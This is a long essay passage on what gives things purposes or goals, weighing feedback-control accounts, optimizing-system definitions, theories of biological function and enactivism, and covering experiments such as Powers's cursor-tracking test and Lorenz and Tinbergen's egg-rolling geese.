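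Another example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, checks which way to move to bring the guess's square closer to 2, takes a small step that way, and repeats. If we overwrite the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. The program as printed gets there from any guess between just above 0 and a little under 16, although Flint says that any starting number will do. From −3 it goes to −1.414, whose square is also 2, and from 100 it overshoots so far that the numbers grow without limit. This fits Flint's more general point that every basin has an edge.

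The marble in its bowl counts as an optimizing system, as Flint accepts for a ball in a valley. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because one wrong bit in the robot's memory could disable the robot.

Flint then tests the definition on a bottle cap. Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions of optimization would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules in a small part of the space they could otherwise occupy. Flint gives two reasons why the bottle and its cap are not an optimizing system. The target set, with all the water inside, is no smaller than the set of states from which the system reaches it. And a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

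That is right if the target is "water inside the bottle". But after a shake, the water settles at the bottom again. If the target is "water at rest at the bottom", the capped bottle is an optimizing system, like the marble in its bowl. The cap widens the basin of attraction, because without it a hard shake would spill the water.

Flint's billiard balls raise the same problem. Flint concludes that they have no target because nudging one while they are rolling changes where they all stop. But they do all stop, so "every ball at rest" could be their target. Flint's satellite is a better example of something the definition excludes, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it shows no tendency to return to the old one.

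So the definition more often rules out a particular target for a thing than the thing itself. Flint does offer ways to tell optimizing systems apart. The most useful here is *retargetability*, whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory would make it take the ball somewhere else, but no tiny change to a ball in a valley would make it settle somewhere else. A tree is in between, because we would have to change the genes in all of its cells to give it a different target.

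A thermostat is easy to retarget by turning the dial, because the heater's response to the temperature passes through a part that we can adjust. This ease of retargeting is closely related to orthogonality.

A critical review accompanying the essay argues that the definition misses what is distinctive about agents. By that definition, bacteria would count as optimizing for infection, and runaway global warming as optimizing for heat. According to the review, an agent also learns, so it can steer many different worlds toward its target without knowing in advance which one it is in.

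### Physics and free energy

Some claims are broader still, such as Worley's that one can model even fundamental physics as feedback. But feedback in the relevant sense has to reduce an error, and two things can affect each other without doing that. A satellite and the Earth pull on each other, so the position of each affects the motion of the other, but nothing brings the satellite back to its old orbit after a nudge.

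Physicists can also describe motion in terms that sound purposeful, by saying that a system follows the path that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. According to Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel used such principles to argue that teleological explanation isn't special to biology, since we can put classical mechanics in teleological language too. He was right that we can, but the satellite obeys the same principle before and after the nudge, so the principle doesn't give it a target that it holds against disturbances.

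The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is a more elaborate attempt to describe living things, and much else, in the same terms. If a model gives an observation the probability p, its *surprisal* is −ln p, so unlikely observations have high surprisal. Beni and Friston (2024) explain in *Carving teleology at its joints* that *variational free energy* is an upper limit on surprisal, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low. The rough idea is that anything that lasts must keep returning to its typical states, which we can describe as avoiding surprises.

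We can do the same for a pendulum in a gusty wind. It spends most of its time near the vertical. If its angles follow a bell curve with a spread of σ, the surprisal at an angle θ is

θ²/(2σ²) + a constant

Any movement toward the vertical therefore lowers the surprisal. But we got the formula from the fact that the pendulum is usually near the vertical, so we explain nothing more about why it returns there by saying that it expects to hang straight down and acts to make this come true.

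Nave's central complaint in *Every body's gotta eat* (2022) is that the free energy principle reduces the autonomy of living things to a stability that "pendulums and people alike" could share. If having goals means only having this stability, Nave argues, then goals are either everywhere or nowhere. In the 1960s, the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby had accepted something like the view that they are everywhere. He held that every machine that goes to equilibrium selects a stable state, as a pendulum does when it comes to rest, and that the more interesting cases differ only in scale.

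In Nave's view, a system has its own existence as a goal only if it must keep rebuilding its parts to stop them breaking down. A bacterium has to do this with its membrane and enzymes. The control centre for Britain's electricity grid does not. It keeps the power lines at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand and bringing in reserves, such as water stored near the top of a mountain in Wales. It depends on its own success, because it runs on electricity, but if the power fails, its wires and transistors remain intact and it can start again later.

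This difference is real, and it groups the thermostat and the torpedo with the marble. But it explains what it takes to have *survival* as a goal better than it explains goals in general. A torpedo destroys itself when it hits the ship, so if it has a goal, that goal is not its own survival.

Friston doesn't think that everything has goals in the full sense either. Beni and Friston distinguish systems that only reduce their current free energy from those that can also model what would happen if they acted differently. They conclude that people can have goals but the weather and evolution can't. An ordinary thermostat presumably can't either, while the machine that simulated ten throws before choosing one would have a better claim to a goal. But this distinction depends on the ability to plan, not on the free energy principle alone, since both kinds of system reduce free energy.

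### Can a definition that excludes so little be informative?

Nagel's worry about a superfluous concept is a good one if "has a purpose" is a yes-or-no question, but weaker if purpose comes in degrees. Everything has a temperature, yet it is still useful to know that an oven is at 200 °C. A scale of goal-directedness could be useful in the same way, but so far it is unclear what it should measure.

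A narrower definition can tell us more about how a system will behave. If a system corrects its errors through a sensor, and we could change the sensor's connection to the correction, then a false reading will send the system to the wrong place, a new reference value will give it a new target, and reversing the connection will make it increase its errors. None of this applies to the marble. We can block its path or tilt the bowl, but we can't give it a false reading of where the bottom is. So requiring a separate sensor isn't just an arbitrary way to exclude marbles, because systems with one can go wrong in ways a marble can't.

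A thermostat still meets the requirement. Anyone who is sure that a thermostat has no purpose of its own needs a further condition, such as Nave's self-maintenance or Beni and Friston's planning, and either one would also exclude the torpedo.

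## Does the process that shaped a thing give it a purpose?

A spoon has no sensor and corrects nothing, so unlike a thermostat, it doesn't meet the feedback requirement. But anyone can say what a spoon is for. In *The Purpose of Purpose*, Worley accounts for this by looking at the person who made the spoon. Suppose a woman carves a spoon out of wood, finds that it holds too little soup, and hollows it out further until it holds enough. She senses a result and corrects it, so the process of making the spoon includes a feedback loop, even though the finished spoon doesn't have one.

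The same step leads from a clock back to the clockmaker and from the preset heater back to its installer. Worley also applies it to a machine-learning model that runs without feedback, because feedback shaped the model during training.

### What it costs to go up a level

Looking at how the spoon was made explains why it suits its job, but this places the purpose in the carver rather than the spoon. If the handle snaps, the spoon does nothing about it, but the carver may repair it because she was the one steering toward a usable spoon. The spoon's purpose is *derived* from hers, like the extrinsic purpose that a knife gets from its maker or user.

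Nahas holds that an artifact has a function because it takes part in an agent's activity and contributes to the agent's goal. He rejects the artifact model partly because, if a spoon's purpose depends on a person's, we need to explain the person's purpose some other way.

It is also unclear which loop to step up to, because a single object can have several loops above it, with different targets. The carver may sell spoons and care only about her income, and her customer may use the spoon to mark a row of carrots. Tugby mentions a rock that someone uses as a coffee table. The rock has no maker, so we have to step up to the user.

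More seriously, the step makes counterexamples hard to find. Worley's evidence is that whenever something seems to have a purpose, we find something to model as feedback. But if we may look at the thing, its maker, its users, its ancestors and whatever influenced them, we will find feedback near almost anything on an inhabited planet, so finding it tells us very little about purpose.

When a carver makes a spoon, the wood shavings come from the same feedback loop as the spoon, but they aren't for anything. The difference is that the carver checked how well the spoon held soup and adjusted it, but paid no attention to the shape of the shavings. So we could say that a thing derives a purpose from a loop only if the loop corrected the thing's effects toward a target, or if the thing now helps a loop reach its target.

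With this restriction, Worley's claim could turn out to be false. Living things are a good test. A heart is for pumping blood, but nobody made it. Natural selection is the only feedback loop outside the animal that could have shaped hearts by correcting their effects.

### Plankton with two answers

Some living things have both their own feedback loop and a history of selection, and a behaviour's purpose can differ depending on which we use to define it. In a 1973 article, Larry Wright describes plankton that swim up and down to keep the light around them constant. Constant light is their goal, but the function of the swimming is the benefit that accompanies that light.

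Wright took the benefit to the plankton to be a steady supply of oxygen, but Okasha thinks safety from predators is more likely. If Okasha is right, Wright was wrong about the function but could still be right about the goal. We can discover the goal by moving lamps around a tank and watching how the plankton respond, but to discover the function we need to know why some of their ancestors survived and others died.

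Whether the goal and the function differ depends on how the swimming protects the plankton. If their predators stay near the surface, light is only a cue to depth, as the thermometer's reading is a cue to the warmth of the room. But if the predators hunt by sight, dim light itself protects the plankton. Okasha argues that in cases of this second kind, where a behaviour produces a result that leads to a benefit, selection favours both the result and the benefit. For example, a bird's dance attracts a mate, and the mating leads to chicks. We could call either attracting a mate or producing chicks the function of the dance, and the choice is partly a convention. If we choose "attracting a mate", the function is the same as the goal.

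Many traits have functions but no goals. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers are trying to reach, because antlers don't do anything by themselves. Goals belong to behaviours and processes, and when a behaviour has a goal, we can usually say the animal has it too. For example, if the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, that is also the swallow's goal in flying south.

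### Taste buds

An adaptation executor, such as a person who eats sweet things because doing so helped their ancestors, doesn't steer toward having descendants. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, wrote that organisms in general are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection acted on past generations and left today's animals with mechanisms that respond to their surroundings, not to how many offspring they have.

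Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, illustrated this with taste buds, which evolved when sugar and fat were scarce and haven't changed now that both are cheap.

According to the LessWrong Wiki, if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, a person who had been eating too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. That would be negative feedback, because the person's tastes would change to correct the results of their diet. Our actual taste buds are more like the preset heater, which keeps giving 2 kW after the weather has changed.

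Eating does involve feedback of another kind. People get hungry when they haven't eaten and usually stop eating when they are full, so they steer toward having enough food inside them. As with sweating, whether a person is steering or executing an adaptation depends on which target we ask about.

A chess program only executes instructions, yet we say that it is trying to win. It works out the positions that its moves could lead to and scores them by how likely they are to lead to a win. A man who reaches for a second slice of cake makes no such estimate of his future grandchildren. One could object that people are still trying to have as many descendants as possible, and that an outdated picture of the world may be misleading them. But the cake wouldn't taste worse if a doctor told the man that it would reduce his number of grandchildren, and many people choose to have few children or none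 while fully understanding the effect on their number of descendants.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, also separates past from present. Calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, so the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps now. Present results can even be misleading. If fever evolved to fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may still have fewer children than people who never had a fever, because they were the most seriously ill. That would not show that fever isn't an adaptation.

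### Is past selection enough?

If a trait keeps running after its benefit has gone, does it still have its function? Philosophers give two main answers. On the *selected-effect theory*, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it, so past selection is enough to give it that function. On the *goal-contribution theory*, a part's function is what it contributes to the goals of the system it belongs to.

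The selected-effect theory grew out of the same 1973 article as the plankton. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits that article with reorienting the whole debate, and describes much of what philosophers wrote in the next twenty years as refinements of Wright's idea. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two things are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

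A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping kept our ancestors alive, which explains why we have hearts. The noise is also a result of having a heart, but it didn't help our ancestors survive, so it doesn't explain why we have hearts and fails Wright's first condition. Wright's wording also covers chairs, which people keep making because they are good to sit on.

The best argument for the selected-effect theory is that it explains how a part can fail. A heart too deformed to pump is still *supposed* to pump, whereas a stone that doesn't pump isn't failing at anything. Neither can pump, so we explain the difference by their histories rather than their current abilities. The deformed heart came from a line of hearts that survived because they pumped. This is one reason the philosopher Ruth Millikan defines "proper functions" by history, and she emphasizes that some items can't perform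 the proper functions they have. The theory also explains a trait by its effects without requiring a designer or a cause that comes after its effect, because the effects that matter are those of earlier instances of the trait.

But if only history counts, traits can have functions that seem out of date or lack functions that seem obvious. Some fish live in complete darkness and still have eyes. Their ancestors' eyes were for seeing, so on the simplest version of the theory theirs are too. A defender could count only recent selection, but would then have to decide how recent. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with flippers that selection presumably shaped for swimming, so digging would not count as a function of the flippers. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, whose arguments Tugby sets out, thinks digging is obviously one of their functions, however they evolved. And if a heart identical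 to yours came together by chance inside a living body, it would have no function by this theory, even though it kept that body alive.

Boorse and Nagel defended the goal-contribution theory. In Boorse's version, a thing performs a function when what it is doing helps a goal-directed system reach its goal. A turtle's flippers perform a function when they dig, because digging helps the turtle reproduce. A pocketbook that stops a bullet and saves a soldier's life also performs a function, although only once. Pocketbooks would have to stop bullets regularly for that to be a function they *have*.

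The history of medicine offers a good argument for this theory. William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection. Harvey studied what the heart contributes to a living animal and didn't need to know about its ancestors. Doctors and engineers still work this way. A defender of selected effects can reply that Harvey discovered the function without knowing what *made* it the function, as people recognized water without knowing its chemistry. That reply is fair, but it doesn't help with the turtles, where the contribution exists without the history.

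Requiring a goal also excludes effects that nobody would call functions. The moon causes tides, but that isn't its function, because the moon isn't contributing to the goal of anything. If any effect on a larger system counted as a function, causing tides would be a function of the moon, and making rainbows would be a function of mist.

Noses hold up glasses, and seeing clearly helps people reach their goals. If most people wore glasses, Boorse's theory would therefore make holding them up a normal function of the nose. The philosopher Karen Neander considers this plainly wrong, while Boorse accepts it. The selected-effect theory avoids the problem because people shaped the glasses to fit their noses.

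| Case | Selected-effect theory | Goal-contribution theory |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy heart pumps blood | a function | a function |
| A deformed heart can't pump | it fails at a function it still has | it fails, because hearts typically pump |
| Turtles dig with their flippers | not a function, unless selection has also favoured digging | a function |
| Fish in total darkness have eyes | the eyes are still for seeing, on the simplest version | the eyes have no such function now |
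| Noses hold up glasses | not a function | a function, if it is common enough |

Boorse explains failure by comparison with what is typical. A heart is failing if it contributes less to survival and reproduction than hearts usually do in people of the same age and sex. This works as long as most hearts are healthy. But if an epidemic damaged nearly everyone's eyes, poor sight would become typical, and by this standard we could no longer say that all those eyes were failing.

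Tugby suggests that we don't have to choose one theory for every purpose, because "What is it for?" can mean either "Why is it there?" or "What does it do?" In biology, answering the first question usually requires a history of selection, while the answer to the second is the part's contribution to the whole. Tugby prefers the goal-contribution theory as the general account because it can include the history too. If pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, those contributions explain why there are hearts today.

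The goal-contribution theory also gives Worley a better way to go up a level, which is to look at the whole that a part now serves instead of whatever made the part. The metal strip in a thermostat is for sensing temperature because the thermostat uses it to hold the room at 20 °C, and this would be true even if a factory had made the strip to decorate a lamp. A heart has its function because it supplies blood to a body that steers toward many targets, such as a steady temperature. The spoon is for eating soup while someone is eating soup with it. On this view, purpose still comes from feedback, but a part without feedback of its own can get its purpose from the feedback in the whole it serves.

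It can still be unclear which feedback loop matters. Eating insects helps a bird survive, helps its genes spread and helps limit the number of insects. We can't say which of these effects are functions of eating insects until we know which of the larger systems really have goals.

### Is natural selection a feedback loop?

The selected-effect theory requires only that selection favoured an effect, whether or not it did so through feedback. But anyone who thinks purpose is feedback, and who wants to trace the purpose of fur or eyes to their evolutionary history, needs natural selection to have something like a sensor, a controller and a reference value.

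Take some mice whose climate has become colder. Their fur is 10 mm thick on average, while the thickness that would now leave a mouse with the most offspring is 14 mm. The cold kills more of the thinly furred mice, and the survivors average 10.8 mm. Suppose that their young inherit half of this difference. The next generation then averages 10.4 mm, and the gap has shrunk from 4 mm to 3.6 mm. If every generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, then after n generations

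gap = 4 × 0.9ⁿ

and after 20 generations it is about half a millimetre. If the climate warmed up again, the change would go into reverse.

This looks much like a heater correcting a room's temperature. The nearest thing to a sensor is the difference in survival, which depends on how badly a mouse's fur suits the climate, and the nearest thing to a controller is inheritance, which turns that difference into a change in the next generation. We can also break the link between the two and leave both ends working, which was the test that distinguished the thermostat from the marble. If fur thickness depended only on what a mouse ate as a pup, the cold would kill just as many thinly furred mice and the survivors would breed as before, but the next generation's fur would average 10 mm again.

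The loop also has a reference value, in the sense of a reading at which it makes no further correction. Selection stops changing the average when the fur suits the climate. This value isn't stored anywhere, but neither is the speed that Watt's governor maintains.

So it seems reasonable to call this case feedback, though of an unusual kind. Selection corrects the population rather than any single mouse. The correction also depends on luck, because selection can't favor thicker fur unless some mouse happens to have it. And it is hard to say what would count as a false reading. Suppose somebody feeds the thinly furred mice all winter and they survive. We could say their survival gives a misleading reading of how well their fur suits the cold, or that it correctly shows thin fur is good enough for mice with a rich diet.

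Dog breeding is a clearer example of a feedback loop than natural selection. A breeder measures her dogs, compares them with a standard and chooses which ones will breed. If her ruler is wrong, the dogs come out the wrong length, and if she changes the standard, the breed changes too. We can therefore trace a dachshund's shape to a person with a target, whereas the process that shaped a wild animal only behaves like a feedback loop, and only for certain traits.

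In other cases, selection doesn't behave like negative feedback. Suppose bacteria with a new gene leave 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a tenth each generation, so carriers go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in just under a hundred generations. At first, the more carriers there are, the faster their number rises, which is positive feedback. The process ends when no non-carriers are left to replace, and it hasn't held any quantity steady against disturbances.

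A fruit fly that Okasha describes is good evidence that selection as a whole does not steer toward a single target, such as animals that reproduce as well as possible. Some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that kills sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm than other males, but all the surviving sperm carry the variant, so it can spread. If the target were flies that reproduce well, selection would be moving the population further from it.

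Okasha also describes the liver fluke, a parasite that changes the behaviour of ants. An infected ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Selection favoured the climbing, so on the selected-effect theory it has a function, but that function is to help the fluke, even though the climbing may well kill the ant. A history of selection can therefore give a behaviour a function without giving the animal that performs it a purpose. These cases are exceptions, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress most conflicts among their genes. Okasha thinks this is why it usually works to treat an animal as if it had one overall goal. But he agrees with the standard view that evolution itself has no goal, even though many of its products do.

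The mice also help to explain the taste for sugar. If people who love sugar now have fewer children, selection should slowly weaken the taste. But even if the gap closed by a tenth per generation, as in the mice, about two thirds of it would remain after four human generations, or roughly a century, and diets can change completely in that time. So even where selection works as feedback, it can be too slow to keep up with a changing environment, and animals keep behaving in ways that suited an earlier one.

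### Purposes that come from staying alive

According to *enactivism*, which studies minds as part of the activity of living bodies, an organism's own purposes come from its need to maintain itself, not from a designer or natural selection. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) develop a theory of agency that draws on this tradition. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but that the standards by which we judge them come from different places. A thermostat's users decide what temperature it should keep. In a cell, each part has a function because it helps maintain the organization that produces and repairs the parts. If the cell stops maintaining this organization, it falls apart, so some states are better than others for the cell itself.

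Bacteria that swim toward glucose are a standard example. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami quote a description of glucose as an "object worth pursuing" for the bacterium in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*. On the enactive view, glucose is worth pursuing because the bacterium needs energy to keep rebuilding itself. Attractiveness is not a chemical property of glucose, since other substances also attract bacteria.

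This account has an advantage over the selected-effect theory because it depends on what the bacterium needs now. If an exact copy of a bacterium came together by chance, it would have no ancestors, and therefore no selected functions, but it would still have to feed itself or die. The account also excludes the thermostat, as Nave's similar requirement did, because a thermostat stays intact however cold the room gets.

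A control theorist can reply that the need for food explains why the bacterium's behaviour matters to it, but not what the behaviour is aimed at. A bacterium compares the glucose concentration around it with the concentration a moment earlier, and keeps going for longer when it is rising. If a chemist adds a substance that has the same effect on its sensors as glucose but contains no energy it can use, the bacterium will swim toward it and starve. As with the plankton, what the bacterium steers by differs from what it needs, and we have to look at the feedback loop to find out which is which.

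The control theorist can also say that whether a system has a target is a separate question from where the target comes from. Nagel separated the two questions in his definition, which covered people, animals and machines. An engineer chose the thermostat's setting and evolution shaped a mammal's body temperature, but we can find either target by disturbing the system and seeing what it restores.

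People often steer toward things that do nothing to keep them alive. Symons describes research on the Efe, who live by hunting and gathering in the Ituri Forest in central Africa. When the research was done, about half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a supply that lasted 12 hours. It would be strange to deny that the purpose of this 11-hour trip was to get something to smoke. But smoking badly damaged their health, and tobacco had reached them too recently for selection to have favoured smoking it.

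An enactivist could answer that a living thing maintains more than its body. A smoking habit, for example, keeps itself going because each cigarette helps bring on the craving for the next. Nahas offers a broader version of this idea, in which an agent pursues a way of life made up of many activities that fit together over its lifetime. Such a way of life can include the trip to the village. But this breadth makes it harder to say what the requirement excludes, since almost anything a person does regularly could be part of a way of life.

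Froese and colleagues raise a different worry, about any theory that identifies purpose with the way a system is organized. If a man climbs a hill because he wants to, and the organization of his brain and body is already enough to produce the climbing, then his purpose seems to contribute nothing to it. They propose that behaviour with a purpose must differ measurably from behaviour without one, in a way that ordinary physiology doesn't already explain. They suggest that purposes show up as extra unpredictability in what the body does, but admit that this is speculative.

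The control theorist doesn't have to show that purpose is a cause in its own right. If steering toward a target just *is* having a sensor, a controller and a system arranged in a certain way, then the purpose isn't something extra that pushes the system along. Similarly, the heat of a gas has no effects beyond those of its moving molecules, but the gas is still hot. An enactivist who identifies purpose with self-maintenance can say the same thing.

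López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves find enactivism incomplete because it often fails to specify what internal organization an organism needs to anticipate events and act on them selectively. They also treat purposes that come from within as one sign of life among several, which is not enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. Someone might one day build a thermostat that had to keep its room warm to go on repairing its own worn parts. By the enactive standard, it would have its own reason to keep the room at 20 °C, but its feedback loop could be exactly the same as an ordinary thermostat's.

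## How can experiments tell feedback from adaptation?

A valve that closes when it senses water can stop the flow through a pipe, and so can a rock that happens to be the right size. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the rock as an example of something that produces an outcome only by accident. Someone who sees only that no water comes out can't tell whether the pipe contains a rock or a valve. The preset heater also hit its target by accident, when the oven made up for the frost.

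Failure is almost as hard to interpret. A cuttlefish catches prey by shooting out its tentacles, and if someone pulls the prey away just after the tentacles start to move, they miss. The strike therefore seems to run without feedback, but Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, objects that the change is too abrupt to tell us much. Any feedback loop fails if a disturbance is too large or too quick for it. A pigeon can steer, but in a hurricane it may move just like a rock of the same weight. I think the objection is partly right. The miss shows that the tentacles can't correct their path in that short time, but not that the cuttlefish couldn't follow prey that moved away more slowly.

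### Disturbing a guessed variable

When a man carries a sofa from a van into his living room, the sofa ends up in the room and the man ends up tired. Yin suggests finding out which result he wants by offering to carry the sofa for him. He will refuse if he wants to get tired, but if he wants the sofa in the room, he will accept and then object if we start carrying it back to the van.

Powers developed this idea into a procedure, which he called the test for the controlled quantity:

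1. Guess a variable that the system might be holding steady.
2. Disturb it, and work out how much it would vary if the system did nothing to oppose the disturbance.
3. See whether it varies much less than that, because the system's actions cancel the disturbance.
4. Block the system's view of the variable, and check that it then stops holding it steady.

In experiments that Powers published in 1978, a person moved a handle to control a bar of light, or cursor, on a screen. A computer added a slowly changing random disturbance, which the person couldn't see, so that

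cursor position = handle position + disturbance

Powers asked practised people to hold the cursor level with a row of dots for a minute. They kept it there to within about 2 per cent of its full range. The handle's movement mirrored the disturbance, going down when the disturbance pushed the cursor up.

In another version the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The one handle moved all four, two of them in one direction and two in the other. The person picked one cursor and held it steady while the others wandered. Powers reports these typical correlations, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

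| What he compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The steady cursor and the handle | below 0.1 |
| The steady cursor and its own disturbance | below 0.1 |
| That disturbance and the handle | above 0.99 |
| The other cursors, or their disturbances, and the handle | 0 to 0.8 |

The first and third rows seem to contradict each other because the handle matches the disturbance almost perfectly but hardly correlates with the cursor, which is the person's only way of detecting the disturbance. The correlation with the cursor is low because the handle has already removed nearly all the effect of the disturbance from the cursor. Suppose the handle and the disturbance vary by equal amounts and have a correlation of −0.99. The cursor then varies a tenth as much as it would if they were unrelated, and its correlation with the handle is only about 0.07. A psychologist looking for the stimulus that caused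 the movements would probably dismiss the cursor as irrelevant.

Powers also calculated a stability factor

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

where the expected variance is what the cursor would have if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated. S is near 0 for a cursor that nobody is controlling, at least over a long run. For the controlled cursor it was typically between −4 and −9, which means that the cursor varied between a fifth and a tenth as much as expected. When Powers covered that cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person could no longer hold it steady. Covering the other three had no effect.

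The test depends on guessing the right variable. Powers also asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant. For example, someone might keep the first and fourth cursors level. Both would then move up and down, and neither would pass the test by itself, but the difference between their positions would. Powers counted 16 features of the display that a person could hold constant, including three cursors in a straight line, though only one at a time because there was only one handle.

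The first three steps are not enough to identify feedback, because the feedforward heater would also pass them in cold weather. It raises its power as the outdoor temperature falls and so keeps the room at 20 °C. Opening a window would show that it doesn't use feedback, since its outdoor thermometer can't detect the open window. Powers's experiment avoids this problem because the person can't sense the disturbance directly. The fourth step also excludes the marble in its bowl, which resists a push but has no sensor to cover.

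In one of Yin's examples, an experimenter puts an irritant on the front leg of a frog whose brain is disconnected from its spinal cord, and the frog wipes it off with its back leg. If the experimenter first moves the front leg to a different position, the back leg still reaches the irritant, so the wipe can't be a single fixed movement. But the spinal cord might have sensed the front leg's position before the wipe began, in which case the frog was using feedforward. To find out whether the frog can correct the wipe, we would have to move the front leg during it.

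Yin and colleagues looked for a controlled variable in six hungry rats that pressed a lever for food. They raised the average number of presses needed for each pellet from 5 to 10 and then to 20. At 20 presses per pellet, a rat that kept pressing at its old rate would have gotten a quarter as much food. The rats instead pressed faster and got pellets at a roughly constant rate, so Yin concludes that this rate was the controlled variable.

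This is good evidence against a preset rate of pressing, but it doesn't show how quickly the rats corrected their behaviour. The figures are averages taken after at least two training sessions at each setting, so the rats could have adjusted from one pellet to the next or learned a new rate over several sessions. Free food would be a cleaner disturbance. On Powers's analysis, a rat that keeps its supply at 2 pellets a minute, with each pellet requiring 10 presses, presses 20 times a minute. If we add one free pellet a minute, it should press 10 times a minute, and if we add two, it should stop. Powers says observations of real animals agree with this prediction.

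Even when there is a feedback loop, the test reveals more about the loop's target than about how the loop works. In one experiment Powers changed the equipment so that the handle moved the cursor more near the edges of the screen than in the middle. Most people didn't notice, and they held the cursor as steadily as before. But the graph of handle position against disturbance, which had been a straight line, became a curve. The curve described the link between the handle and the cursor, but someone who saw only the graph might think it described how people respond to a stimulus.

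### Taking the egg away from a goose

An experimenter can also remove a result, rather than disturb it, and see which parts of the behaviour continue. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen did this in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, puts her bill behind the egg and draws it back toward her. The egg tends to roll sideways, so she also moves her bill from side to side to keep it in line.

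If someone takes the egg away once the goose has started pulling it, she goes on drawing her empty bill back to the nest, but the sideways movements stop. So the pull needs no signal from the egg once it has begun, and in that respect it is a preset action. The sideways movements do depend on the egg, and they also affect where it goes next, as feedback requires. The goose combines adapted behaviour with steering by feedback in one act lasting a few seconds.

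(Summaries sometimes lose this distinction. A student tutorial from the publisher Macmillan has the goose continue the side-to-side movement as well after the egg has gone.)

The sideways movements would also stop if they were simple reactions to being touched by an egg. To show that they correct an error, we would have to apply Powers's test to them by pushing the egg gently to the left and right and seeing whether the goose's bill moves to bring it back each time. The result for the pull also applies only to the pull, not to egg retrieval as a whole. If a goose that reached the nest without an egg looked around and went back for it, retrieving eggs would involve feedback on a longer timescale, as a snake's hunt does.

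### Spoiling the reward

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or merely out of habit. To find out which, psychologists use *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some, and then let it press the lever again. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria Okasha describes, holds that a rat that still presses is acting out of habit.

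Experimenters usually deliver no food during the test, because the rat could taste it, dislike it and press less next time, which would be ordinary feedback from the result. Without food, the rat can press less only by using its knowledge that this lever brings that food and that the food is now bad. Pressing also tends to fade when no food comes, so the experimenter needs a comparison group whose food is still good. The value of the food is affecting what the rats do if those with bad food press less than the comparison group, say 3 times a minute rather than 10, but not if both groups press equally often.

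Dickinson's second criterion is that the animal must be sensitive to whether its action causes the reward. If food that used to follow one action starts to follow another, the animal must be able to learn this. Yin describes pigeons that fail a test of this kind. An experimenter lit a small disc shortly before giving them food, and they began to peck at it, although the food would have come anyway. When the experimenter then made a peck cancel the food, the pigeons kept pecking. In Yin's view they were approaching a sign of food. Outside a laboratory, this usually brings an animal closer to the food, and pecking hardly ever makes food go away.

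A simple feedback loop has the same limitation. Yin points out that if someone made a room get hotter whenever a person sweated, the person would sweat more. A thermostat arguably meets Dickinson's first criterion, because it stops heating as soon as we turn the dial down, but it can't meet the second. If we replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room. So "goal-directed" is used much more strictly in this research than by Mayr or Nagel. As Okasha notes, they would have counted an insect that flies toward a light as goal-directed, while psychologists use such insects as examples of what the term should exclude.

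Feedback is therefore not enough for goal-directed action in Dickinson's sense. A rat with a habit may keep pressing for food it no longer wants while still correcting the path of its paw to the lever. Feedback isn't needed at the time of the action either, since rats get no food during the test. The woman who signs a will meets both criteria, because she would tear it up if she stopped wanting her niece to have the house, and she would use a different document if the law changed.

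According to Dickinson, rats can meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second is too demanding as a general requirement, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which of its actions cause what. He prefers to ask whether the behaviour is so flexible and complex that no simpler explanation will work. More animals could pass this test, but it is vaguer and would be harder to apply in experiments.

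### Two circuits that behave alike

Many circuits inside cells *adapt* in the biologists' sense that their response to a lasting change fades. The bacterium *E. coli* is a well-studied example. It swims in fairly straight runs and changes direction by tumbling. When the concentration of an attractive chemical suddenly rises, the bacterium tumbles much less, but its tumbling rate then returns nearly to its original level. This reset lets it respond to the next change.

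*Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* describes a 2009 search by Ma and colleagues for every simple circuit that could respond strongly to a change in input and then return close to where it started. Three proteins can affect one another, or themselves, in nine ways, and each effect can be positive, negative or absent, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 possible circuits. Ma and colleagues ran over 160 million simulations, with 10,000 sets of values for each circuit, which implies that they tested about 16,000 circuits. If the input rose by 20 per cent, for example, a circuit passed only if its output changed by more than 20 per cent at first and ended up within 2 per cent of its old level.

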